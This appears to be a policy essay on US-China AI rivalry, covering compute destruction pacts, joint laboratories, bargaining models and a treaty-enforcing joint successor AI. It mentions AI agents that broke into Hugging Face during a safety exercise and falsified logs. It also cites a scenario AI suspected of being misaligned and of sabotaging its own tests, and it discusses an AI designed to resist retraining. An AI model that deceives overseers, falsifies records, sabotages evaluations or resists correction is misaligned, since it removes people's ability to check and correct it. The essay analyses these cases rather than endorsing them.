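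Chip factories are worth more than data centres but are harder to use after capture. Most of the factories that make the world's best AI chips are in Taiwan and belong to TSMC, which manufactures for Nvidia. These factories need materials, spare parts and engineering help from several countries. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate.

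China might gain from such an invasion even if it never got a factory working. The United States would lose its main source of new AI chips, while China would lose less because American export controls have pushed it towards making its own. The compute China already had would then matter more, even though China would have no more chips than before and no better models.

The best historical example of captured scientists comes from Germany in 1945, when its rocket programme was years ahead of all others. Wernher von Braun, its technical leader, chose to surrender to the Americans. The Americans recovered about 14 tons of documents that his colleagues had hidden in a mine. They also removed parts for about 100 V-2 missiles from an underground factory before the Soviet Union took over the area. Operation Paperclip later brought roughly 1,600 German specialists from many fields to the United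 States on contracts. Von Braun's team built the rocket that launched the first American satellite in 1958, and then the Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon.

The Soviet Union got the factory and rocket engineers who were mostly more junior. In October 1946 its forces rounded up more than 2,000 specialists from several industries and took them east, often with their families. The rocket engineers helped reproduce the V-2, and a Soviet-built copy flew in 1948. But Soviet designers kept them away from newer work, and most went home in the 1950s.

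The captured knowledge gave both countries a head start. Yet the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit first, in 1957, on a rocket its own engineers had designed. It had the less distinguished Germans and had taken them by force. As with stolen weights, the captor's ability to build afterwards mattered more than what it had captured. Captured material also helped. Soviet teams found over 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic bomb project, estimated had saved about a year.

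The American success with von Braun's team would be hard to repeat with AI researchers. Germany had lost completely, so its scientists had no programme to go back to, and some of them preferred working for the Americans to facing a war crimes investigation. A researcher captured from a country that was still fighting would have more reason to refuse or to do bad work. The German team's work also took years to produce benefits, whereas an AI model can be obsolete in months. And if AIs take over most of the research, the most valuable researchers will be software that its owner can delete before an army arrives.

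Von Braun's team preserved the hidden documents because they were useful to bargain with. The staff of a collapsing AI laboratory might keep a copy of the weights for the same reason, whatever their government had ordered, and a conqueror could then hope to obtain it.

### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

*AI 2040* describes a safeguard that relies on owners being able to destroy their own chips. In the scenario, the United States and China forbid rapid automated AI research but keep building data centres. If the deal collapsed, both sides could race to superintelligence with far more compute than they had when they signed it. The safeguard, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), would remove the additional compute.

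Under the deal, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in Canada, where America could seize them. If the deal ended, each side would try to take the other's data centres, and the owners would destroy their chips first. The new chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running, so either side could shut down the other's chips remotely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the foreign sites are meant to limit violence, because Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Northern Virginia could easily start a world war. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for other hosts, which would gain money and some power over how AI develops.

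Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such exposed data centres could tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them, and that a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, but MACD deliberately makes valuable property easy to attack. The coded messages would not discourage seizure, because the country in a position to seize the chips also sends the codes. Seizing the chips is pointless only if their owner is ready to destroy them first.

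Tom Davidson's main objection, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the victim of a violation might not carry out the destruction. He compares the new compute to dry tinder because it would feed an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster. He estimates from the scenario that the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so *C* times as much compute speeds it up by a factor of about *C* to the power of 0.7.

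| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

On these figures, a victim that took a day to notice a violation in 2040 would be too late. Even in 2033, a few days' delay would give the violator time to copy its new models elsewhere before losing the data centres. Kokotajlo relies on the deal's requirement that laboratories publish their research activity as it happens, so that rival companies and governments can spot a violation at once. Davidson replies, in effect, that the violator would attack the monitoring itself, perhaps with millions of expert-level AIs searching for flaws. He suggests that all countries train their AIs to refuse such work.

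Even if the victim notices a violation in time, fear of retaliation could stop it from enforcing the MACD deal, and the violator could carry on. If China destroys America's new data centres to enforce the deal, America will destroy China's. Under nuclear deterrence, the same fear stops a country from attacking in the first place.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate. By Davidson's account, in 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Both also keep older chips in storage, which MACD doesn't threaten. The United States has 80% of the world's stored chips and China has 8%. Destroying the new data centres would therefore cut China's compute from over half of America's to a tenth. China would still have the algorithms and chip designs it learned during the deal, so it would be better off than before in some ways.

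The destruction would also have to go beyond data centres. If the chip factories survived, a violator could soon replace what it had lost, and if its robots survived, they could rebuild the factories. Davidson concludes that by then MACD would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax its chip export controls, and that companies would resist the destruction of their property far more strongly.

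Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge, but considers this a merit because countries would not destroy compute over a trade dispute, only if they believed a rival was about to leave them powerless. He told 80,000 Hours that if they weren't frightened enough to act, the risk would probably be smaller, and the world would still have had several more years to prepare. But he concedes that countries could misjudge the danger, and calls bad decisions by regulators his team's greatest concern.

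His answer works best early in the deal. In 2033 the new data centres would be a smaller part of the economy, and an intelligence explosion would leave the victim about two weeks to respond. By 2040 the victim would have much more to lose and only hours to decide, so the threat would be least believable when a violation was most dangerous. A third power would make enforcement even harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of America and others within reach of China, America and China would each have to trust the other to destroy its share.

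Forethought's essay suggests two solutions. The first is to let highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a single error could destroy much of the economy, and the deal exists largely because people don't yet trust AIs with that much power. The second is to stop building data centres and let software improve slowly. If the deal then collapsed, the countries would have to build more compute before they could race at full speed.

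Kokotajlo calls the second option very reasonable but prefers to let compute grow, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and plentiful compute would let developers use AI designs that are less efficient but easier to understand. Davidson answers that countries could start with software and add compute later, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

### What coercion can obtain

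Only dependence lets one side keep using the other's AI for its own ends. It works best against countries with few chips and no good models of their own. A government that runs its ministries on a foreign model might change its policy to keep access. China is a poor target because it has both chips and models and is already working to replace its American suppliers.

Force is much better at delaying or destroying AI than at capturing it. An attacker needs the weights, the chips and people willing to run them, and the defender can make the captured AI unusable by removing any one of these. MACD depends on that fact. Force could still appeal to a government that expected to lose the race, since it might be satisfied if nobody won. But to use a rival's AI rather than destroy it, a government would need the rival's cooperation. A threat could help secure that cooperation, but only if the rival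 believed the threat would end once it agreed.

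## Joint projects and shared research

Rival governments could merge their AI work most completely by creating one laboratory that builds models for both countries. Under a more limited arrangement, they would share research findings while each company kept its own models. Some proposals include both the United States and China, while others include only the United States and its allies.

### One laboratory for two countries

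Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published by Lawfare, propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they call OpenSeek. They worry that the country losing an AI race might attack before its rival becomes unbeatable. They doubt that arms control on the nuclear model would help, because giving up frontier AI would also mean giving up the medicines and economic growth it would have brought, whereas building fewer missiles frees money for other uses.

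AI also differs from missiles in that it can be copied, so the leading country could share its best model. If both countries have the same model, neither gains a military advantage from it. But a promise to share would not be credible, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world, so that each country knows it is at the frontier as long as it has the laboratory's latest model.

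To keep OpenSeek ahead, both governments would put their AI spending into it, and it would acquire the world's largest stock of compute. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would split the chips that run finished models, known as inference compute, roughly equally, because otherwise the country with more chips could run far more copies of the same model.

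The United States would give up more under that split than under any other part of the plan. If the split applied to all compute at the October 2026 shares, each country would have 41% of the world's total. China would gain 31 percentage points, and the United States would lose more than two fifths of its compute. Sending most new chips to China until the shares were equal would be easier to accept, but would take years.

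The laboratory would not fully solve the problem of secret projects either. A country that cheated could build on the shared base model, so it would need much less compute than OpenSeek to get slightly ahead. The cheating would also be harder to spot because each country could legitimately keep training its own national version. Goldstein and Salib also do not specify how the two governments would vote or what would happen to the staff and weights if one government left.

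### Intelsat and CERN as models

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* answers more of these questions but gives China a much smaller role. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each member's votes in Intelsat depended on its investment.

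The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They include most of the countries essential for making advanced chips, but not Taiwan, which could join later. Members would fund the project by buying shares, and the project would hire one or more companies to build the AI.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what values it has and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. Together the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet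 the two-thirds requirement. China could join later, but even if it bought the whole 23%, it would have well under the third of votes needed to block a major decision.

The founders would divide control of the encrypted weights between them, for example by using Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the encryption key is a number that marks where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of two holders gets a different point on the line. They need both points to draw the line and find the key, because a single point is consistent with every possible key. With a more complicated curve, the project could require any six of nine holders to cooperate. This method protects stored weights, but someone has to reassemble the key to run the model, so the founders would also need control over the data centres.

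Half of the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches. Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse this. Alternatively, each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, Colossus 2, with 1.15 million H100-equivalents, would reach the limit in roughly 25 days, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger would take about a year.

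For China, this project would be closer to subordination than to merger. China could join the project, which Washington would control, or stay outside and stop training large models. In return for staying outside and stopping, it would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it did neither, members would end all AI-related trade with it.

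A coalition of this kind would combine the AI capabilities of only one side. In the October figures, countries other than the United States and China together have 18% of the world's compute, so allies would increase America's compute by at most a quarter. Their control over the machines and materials for making chips would matter more. A rival might respond by forming its own coalition. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and in 1971 it and its allies set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik.

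Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because its members would insist on checks that make a dictatorship less likely. It describes the design as unfinished, and the design's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

"CERN for AI" is a loose label for several proposals, most of them European, to create a publicly funded AI laboratory. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council and pays according to its national income. CERN does no military work, publishes its results and lets members leave after giving notice.

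CERN's rules on open publication suit physics because nobody expects its discoveries to decide a war. A joint AI laboratory that published everything would give its best model weights to the whole world, but keeping them secret would remove the openness that makes CERN easy to join. The CERN model is a better fit for AI safety research, which both countries could publish while giving up little. That would merge some knowledge but very little capability. Politics has affected even CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

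### Sharing algorithms but not weights

*AI 2040* includes China as an equal but doesn't merge any laboratories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, outlines the arrangement. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training their own models, in data centres that both countries can inspect. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable the models may be and raise it together. Other countries follow the same rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but they have little real say.

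Under a rule called Total Research Transparency, laboratories publish their research as they do it but keep their model weights closed. A Chinese laboratory could read how an American one had trained its latest model and use the same algorithms, but would still have to train its own model.

Sharing algorithms is a much smaller concession than OpenSeek's equal split of chips, because it leaves the ratio of compute between the two countries unchanged, as publishing research does. The ceiling on models does more to equalise the two countries, because once both have reached it, extra chips can only run more copies of permitted models. The extra copies could still be a large advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, America's has grown nine times as much. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth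 to special zones that all parties can monitor.

Companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if their competitors could use them immediately, so governments might have to pay for some of the research. Companies could still compete on compute and data, and for customers.

The table compares the four designs. The column on CERN describes CERN's own rules where the AI proposals vary.

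| | OpenSeek | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China | Nine democracies; China may join later | Mostly European countries | United States and China, then others |
| Weights | One base model, two national versions | Encrypted and divided among founders | Varies; CERN publishes its results | Each company keeps its own |
| Votes | Not specified | By shares; United States has 52% | One per member | Both governments must agree |
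| Funding | Both governments | Members buy shares | Members pay by national income | Mostly companies |
| National projects | May continue, but behind the joint laboratory | Need approval for large models | Continue | Continue below a common ceiling |
| Exit | Not specified | No exit clause | By giving notice | Both sides lose their newest data centres |

### The bargaining problem

Friedman argues that *AI 2040* treats a shared fear of catastrophe as if it were enough for a deal. The United States and China may both have that fear and still disagree about who should keep the lead. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

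A simple model shows when terms exist that both would accept. Suppose the two countries are competing for control of the world's most powerful AI. If they race, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, the United States wins with probability *p* and China wins otherwise. A deal gives the United States a share *x* of control and China the rest, with a smaller chance of disaster, *e*. Washington gains from the deal if

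*x* > *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *e*),

and Beijing gains if

1 − *x* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *e*).

If both governments have the same beliefs and the deal makes disaster less likely, there is always some share that satisfies both. The table uses illustrative figures of a 20% chance of disaster in a race and 5% under a deal.

| Chance that America would win a race | Smallest American share Washington accepts | Largest American share Beijing accepts |
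|---|---|---|
| Both sides say 80% | 67% | 83% |
| Both sides say 60% | 51% | 66% |
| Washington says 90%, Beijing says 65% | 76% | 71% |

In the first row, the two countries can agree on any American share between 67% and 83%. OpenSeek's equal split is outside that range. The United States would accept half only if it thought a race had at least a 41% chance of ending in disaster.

No deal is possible in the last row because each side is too confident. Something like this may be true now. Trump says America is leading "by a lot". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

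The middle row shows what happens if sharing helps China catch up. Suppose the countries sign a deal when America's chance of winning a race is 80%, and sharing algorithms then reduces it to 60%. Beijing would no longer accept an American share above 66%, but Washington would not have signed for less than 67%. Beijing would therefore now prefer racing to any deal that both sides would have accepted at the start. Washington can foresee this, so it has reason to refuse even a deal whose opening terms it likes. Sharing the algorithms gradually would help, provided China had to keep its side of the deal to receive more of them.

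The two governments also want things other than control over the most powerful AI. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might prefer weaker AI that they control to a stronger international system that exposes sensitive research and limits the Party's power. An American president would need Congress to provide money, the Senate to approve a formal treaty, and private companies to give up control of their property. Congress, the Senate or the companies could block a deal that looked good for the country as a whole.

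Supporters of a merger reply that the dangers of racing, including losing control of AI, are large enough to overcome these obstacles. Goldstein and Salib argue that competitors will spend too little on safety because each fears falling behind, whereas a joint laboratory could take its time. In *AI 2040*, Washington seeks a deal after several alarming advances convince it that it can't control AI while the race continues. In the model, such a belief raises *d* and widens the range of acceptable terms. The argument works only if both governments believe in the danger, and a government that thinks it can control its own AI may regard the other side's warnings as a tactic.

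Fear of war has a similar effect and doesn't require anyone to believe in rogue AI. It can also make the leader less confident of winning, since the laggard could stop it by sabotage or force. Washington might then accept a smaller share, or it might spend more on protecting its data centres, which would weaken the laggard's threat.

The side that gives up more could also receive other concessions in return. The two governments could discuss these in their existing talks, since Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the talks on AI. This year's earlier summits produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But a government that expects AI to decide who dominates the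 world will not give up its lead in exchange for soybean purchases, so such concessions are more likely to secure a narrow agreement than a joint laboratory. Friedman, for instance, would offer China some relief from export controls in return for limited commitments, with a withdrawal period for either side.

### The atomic plan of 1946

The United States once offered to put a decisive technology under international ownership. In March 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan for an Atomic Development Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the plan's ideas. The authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still operate less dangerous reactors under licence.

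The committee chose ownership because it did not think inspections alone would work. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, any run by a country would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge what each plant was for. Forethought's limit on large training runs follows similar logic. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would not have a monopoly.

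Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of the year, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

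The plans failed partly because of the order of their steps. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while America still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required America to give up its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet leaders also expected America and its friends to control the authority, since they had most of the votes at the United Nations. Most importantly, Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, with help from spies in the American project, and could reasonably expect to succeed within a few years. Historians still disagree about whether either government wanted an agreement.

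A country that believes it can soon catch up has little reason to join a project that its rival controls. Beijing would have the same objection to Forethought's 52% American vote as Moscow had to the authority. *AI 2040* avoids that problem by giving both governments an equal say, and each opens its data centres to the other. The American lead is now months instead of four years, so Washington would give up less by sharing, but Beijing also has less to gain by waiting for an offer.

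A joint AI project would be harder in some ways than a joint nuclear project would have been in 1946. The American government owned the bombs and the factories then, whereas private companies now own most of the AI. The Soviet Union still had to build its own plants after its spies obtained the bomb design, but someone who leaves a joint AI project with the model weights can run them on any suitable chips.

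### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to merge any of their AI capabilities. They held their first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a regular dialogue between their governments (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Bessent and He led the first round in September, alongside trade talks.

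After a summit at the White House later that month, the two sides formally established what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they did not specify which incidents would qualify.

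Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one government would likely need to warn the other if an AI agent broke into computers in the other's country. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an event must be before they share it. A warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the country that received it would learn little about how to build better AI.

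The dialogue could go somewhat further. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that he has mentioned discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. Better tests would mainly make each country's own AI safer, but comparing results as well as methods could also reveal something about each side's capabilities.

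Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement included this, VOA notes. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

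Washington rejects most limits on developing AI. At the summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump later said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent insists that America must stay ahead because he regards its best models as the main defence against attacks that use Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

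Beijing sounds more favourable to regulation, but its advisers also oppose a slowdown. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for one, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, replied that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a government-linked research institute, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports both remarks, made at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao's exception could matter because it might cover AI that builds its own successors, though neither man was announcing government policy.

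Chinese officials mainly ask for equal treatment and access to technology. Foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that their two countries should cooperate more on AI and stop treating so much of it as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The day before, the state newspaper China Daily complained in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China.

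Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI and dislikes coalitions that exclude China. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles, as Zeng Yue of China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Beijing would probably object to Forethought's project, which starts with nine democracies, for the same reason.

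Chinese scholars who favour cooperation propose far less than a merger. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) suggests beginning with less sensitive subjects such as risk assessment, climate and public health, and advises against rushing into military talks or technical cooperation. He rejects any "G2" in which the two countries would run AI between them, an arrangement that both OpenSeek and *AI 2040* come close to. He does favour sharing basic algorithms, but his aim is to help poorer countries catch up. The state-run China Economic Net goes a little further in *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), which describes the two countries' strengths as complementary and suggests joint research in the public interest.

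McGuire thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows, and even those are not yet secure. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but in December The Free Press Journal still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Gong wants the two governments to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

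## Replacing both sides' AIs with a joint successor

To create a joint successor, two rival nations would together design a new AI to enforce their agreement, then replace their existing AIs with it. Neither would have a national system left to cheat with, so neither could secretly keep a better model, as a member of a shared laboratory can, or walk away from the agreement, as a party to a treaty can. This would be the most complete kind of merger, and it is far beyond present technology. The fullest description comes from the AI Futures Project, whose first two scenarios call the new AI Consensus-1.

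### The design of Consensus-1

In *AI 2027*, the American superintelligence Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart DeepCent-2 negotiate a peace treaty in July 2028 and recommend it to their governments. The plan has five steps:

1. The two sides agree on the terms.
2. They design Consensus-1 together. Its first aim is to enforce the treaty, and this aim overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it.
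3. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and convert their chip factories to make them.
4. Each side replaces its old chips in stages, while inspectors check that both are keeping the same pace.
5. The converted systems search for any data centres that either side has hidden.

The factories start converting in August, and by October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. The two sides can replace their most important chips early, so breaking the treaty would soon hurt whichever side did it. Inspectors don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat its own AI systems.

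Enforcement would also be automatic, so no government would have to decide whether to act against a violator. The need for that decision is the weak point of Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

An appendix to *AI 2027* describes two possible versions of the new AI, Consensus-1. One always obeys the treaty, and the other pursues a compromise between the two sides' interests. In the ending with Agent-5, the governments choose something like the second, an AI whose goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. Governments would probably find a treaty easier to agree on, because they could still decide anything it doesn't mention. But Consensus-1 would have to interpret the treaty, for example by deciding whether a delivery drone that could carry a bomb counts toward a limit of 10,000 armed drones per country.

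A mistake in Consensus-1's design could be permanent, because the system resists retraining. It has to, since a government that could retrain it alone could turn it against the other. The designers could reduce the risk of a permanent mistake by having it accept changes that both governments approve.

The chips could enforce the same rule. Many phones and servers already use secure boot, in which the manufacturer builds a key into the chip and the chip runs only software with a matching digital signature. A treaty-compliant chip could require two signatures, one from each government, on a fingerprint of the AI's weights. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so the chip would not run the altered file. To upgrade the AI, both governments would have to sign the new version.

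### How far staging replaces trust

The appendix argues that a staged swap "eliminates the need for trust or goodwill on either side". Suppose each side has 100 units of compute and has converted 30 of them. If one side then breaks the treaty, its 30 converted units join all 100 of its rival's units in enforcing the treaty, leaving the defector with 70 units against 130. Between equal sides, a defector is outnumbered from the start of the swap, since even with 1% converted it has 99 units against 101.

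Unequal sides are a harder case. Let the stronger side have *a* units and the weaker side *b*, and let *f* be the fraction of the stronger side's chips that run Consensus-1. If the stronger side defects, it commands (1 − *f*)*a* units and faces *b* + *fa*. It has a majority as long as

*f* < (*a* − *b*)/(2*a*).

If the stronger side starts with 500 units against 100, it keeps its majority until it has converted 40% of its chips, which would leave 300 units on each side. The weaker side can't shorten this period by converting its own chips faster, because those chips would oppose a defection by the stronger side whether or not they had been converted.

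The weaker side therefore has to trust the stronger one during the first part of the swap. But it was in more danger before the swap, when it had 100 units against the stronger side's 500. Each stage shrinks the stronger side's advantage, so a government planning to attack would do best to attack before the first stage. The weaker side could also ask the stronger one to convert first. The stronger side could agree with little risk, since the weaker side would be outnumbered at least five to one if it attacked.

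These figures assume that the converted chips keep running, but their owner may still control the electricity. If the defector can switch off its converted chips before attacking, it faces only its rival's *b* units and keeps its majority for twice as long. The table leaves out the rest of the world. The two rows for *AI 2040* use the compute shares Forethought reports from that plan.

| Compute, stronger side to weaker | Share the stronger side must convert to lose its majority | Same, if it can switch off its converted chips |
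|---|---|---|
| 100 to 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 35 to 20 (*AI 2040*, in 2040) | 21% | 43% |
| 500 to 100 | 40% | 80% |
| 70 to 12 (*AI 2027*) | 41% | 83% |
| 72 to 10 (actual shares, October 2026) | 43% | 86% |
| 80 to 8 (*AI 2040*, before the deal) | 45% | 90% |

Consensus-1 would therefore need some control over power stations, robots and weapons as well as chips. In the scenario, AIs already run much of the economy and the armed forces by 2028, so switching off nearly a third of them would be difficult. It would be much easier in a country where AI mostly wrote software and answered questions.

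The arithmetic also assumes that compute equals strength. A country with fewer chips might win through surprise, better weapons or better AI. Suppose each chip running the defector's old AI accomplishes *k* times as much as any other chip. If both sides start with the same number of chips, the defector has most of the total strength until both have converted a fraction (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of their chips. That fraction is a third if *k* is 2 and 82% if *k* is 10.

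Such a lead could appear quickly. With 30% converted, a defector would need each chip to do 1.86 times as much to catch up. If software research normally doubled what a chip could do each year, and AI made that research 25 times faster, a laboratory could achieve this gain in 13 days. A swap that takes months is therefore safe only if both sides also stop improving their old AIs and each can check that the other has stopped.

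So staging achieves most of what the appendix claims when the two sides are equal and progress has stopped. Otherwise, some trust is still necessary, at least until the stronger side has converted a large share of its chips. Both sides also have to trust Consensus-1 from the first day.

### What the plan depends on

The plan requires a solution to the alignment problem, a design that both sides can inspect, chips that neither can secretly alter, and very little hidden compute.

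According to the appendix, developers who can make a superintelligence follow a company's written rules can also make it follow a treaty. The appendix describes this as impossible today but easy once researchers have solved alignment in general. The treaty is probably harder, because its developers would also have to convince a hostile government that they had succeeded. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, by contrast, the superhuman AIs that designed Consensus-1 are not entirely sure that it will do what they intended, even after it is running on most of the world's chips.

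An episode in *AI 2027*, set in June 2028, shows why a shared design might help with inspection. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests for China to run in its own data centres, using older models, and DeepCent-2 passes. The discussion ends after the Americans reply that DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the tests, since it may have been running security at those data centres for some time.

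With a joint successor, neither side would have to open up its own secret model, because both would have the new one's code, training data and weights. Each could repeat parts of the training to check that the results match, which would rule out some secret changes. But current methods can't reliably show what goals a model has, even with full access to it. Each side would also have to put its best training methods into the design, so the two would have merged much of their knowledge before replacing any chips.

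Beijing would worry about tampering where the chips are made. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025). The company depends on American customers and technology, though inspectors would benefit from having few factories to watch. The two sides could take random chips from each batch, scan their circuits and compare them with the agreed design, but researchers still need a reliable way to do that. *AI 2027* calls its chips tamper-evident, a weaker standard than tamper-proof. An owner might still break into such a chip, but inspectors would be able to tell.

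### What inspectors could verify

Verification means checking that each side is keeping the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, assesses which kinds of AI agreement governments could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It doesn't discuss joint successors, but most steps of the Consensus-1 plan resemble a kind of agreement it covers.

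| Step | Most similar kind of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the AI together | Pooling resources | Yes | Yes |
| Supplying the new chips | Transferring resources | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Checking what data centres run | Regulating data-centre computing | No | Yes |
| Converting weapons | Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

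Weapons may be the most serious gap in the plan. It relies on Consensus-1 having enough physical power to defeat a defector, so Consensus-1 would have to run in drones and missiles as well as data centres. These weapons are mobile and secret, and armed forces won't readily let a rival's inspectors examine them. A government could install Consensus-1 in every data centre and keep an army that still obeyed its old AI.

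Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres, even though they make several pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that some of the computing will involve military secrets. In one of their proposals, simple devices in each data centre would record what its chips do, and a separate data centre that both countries had inspected would analyse the records without revealing their contents.

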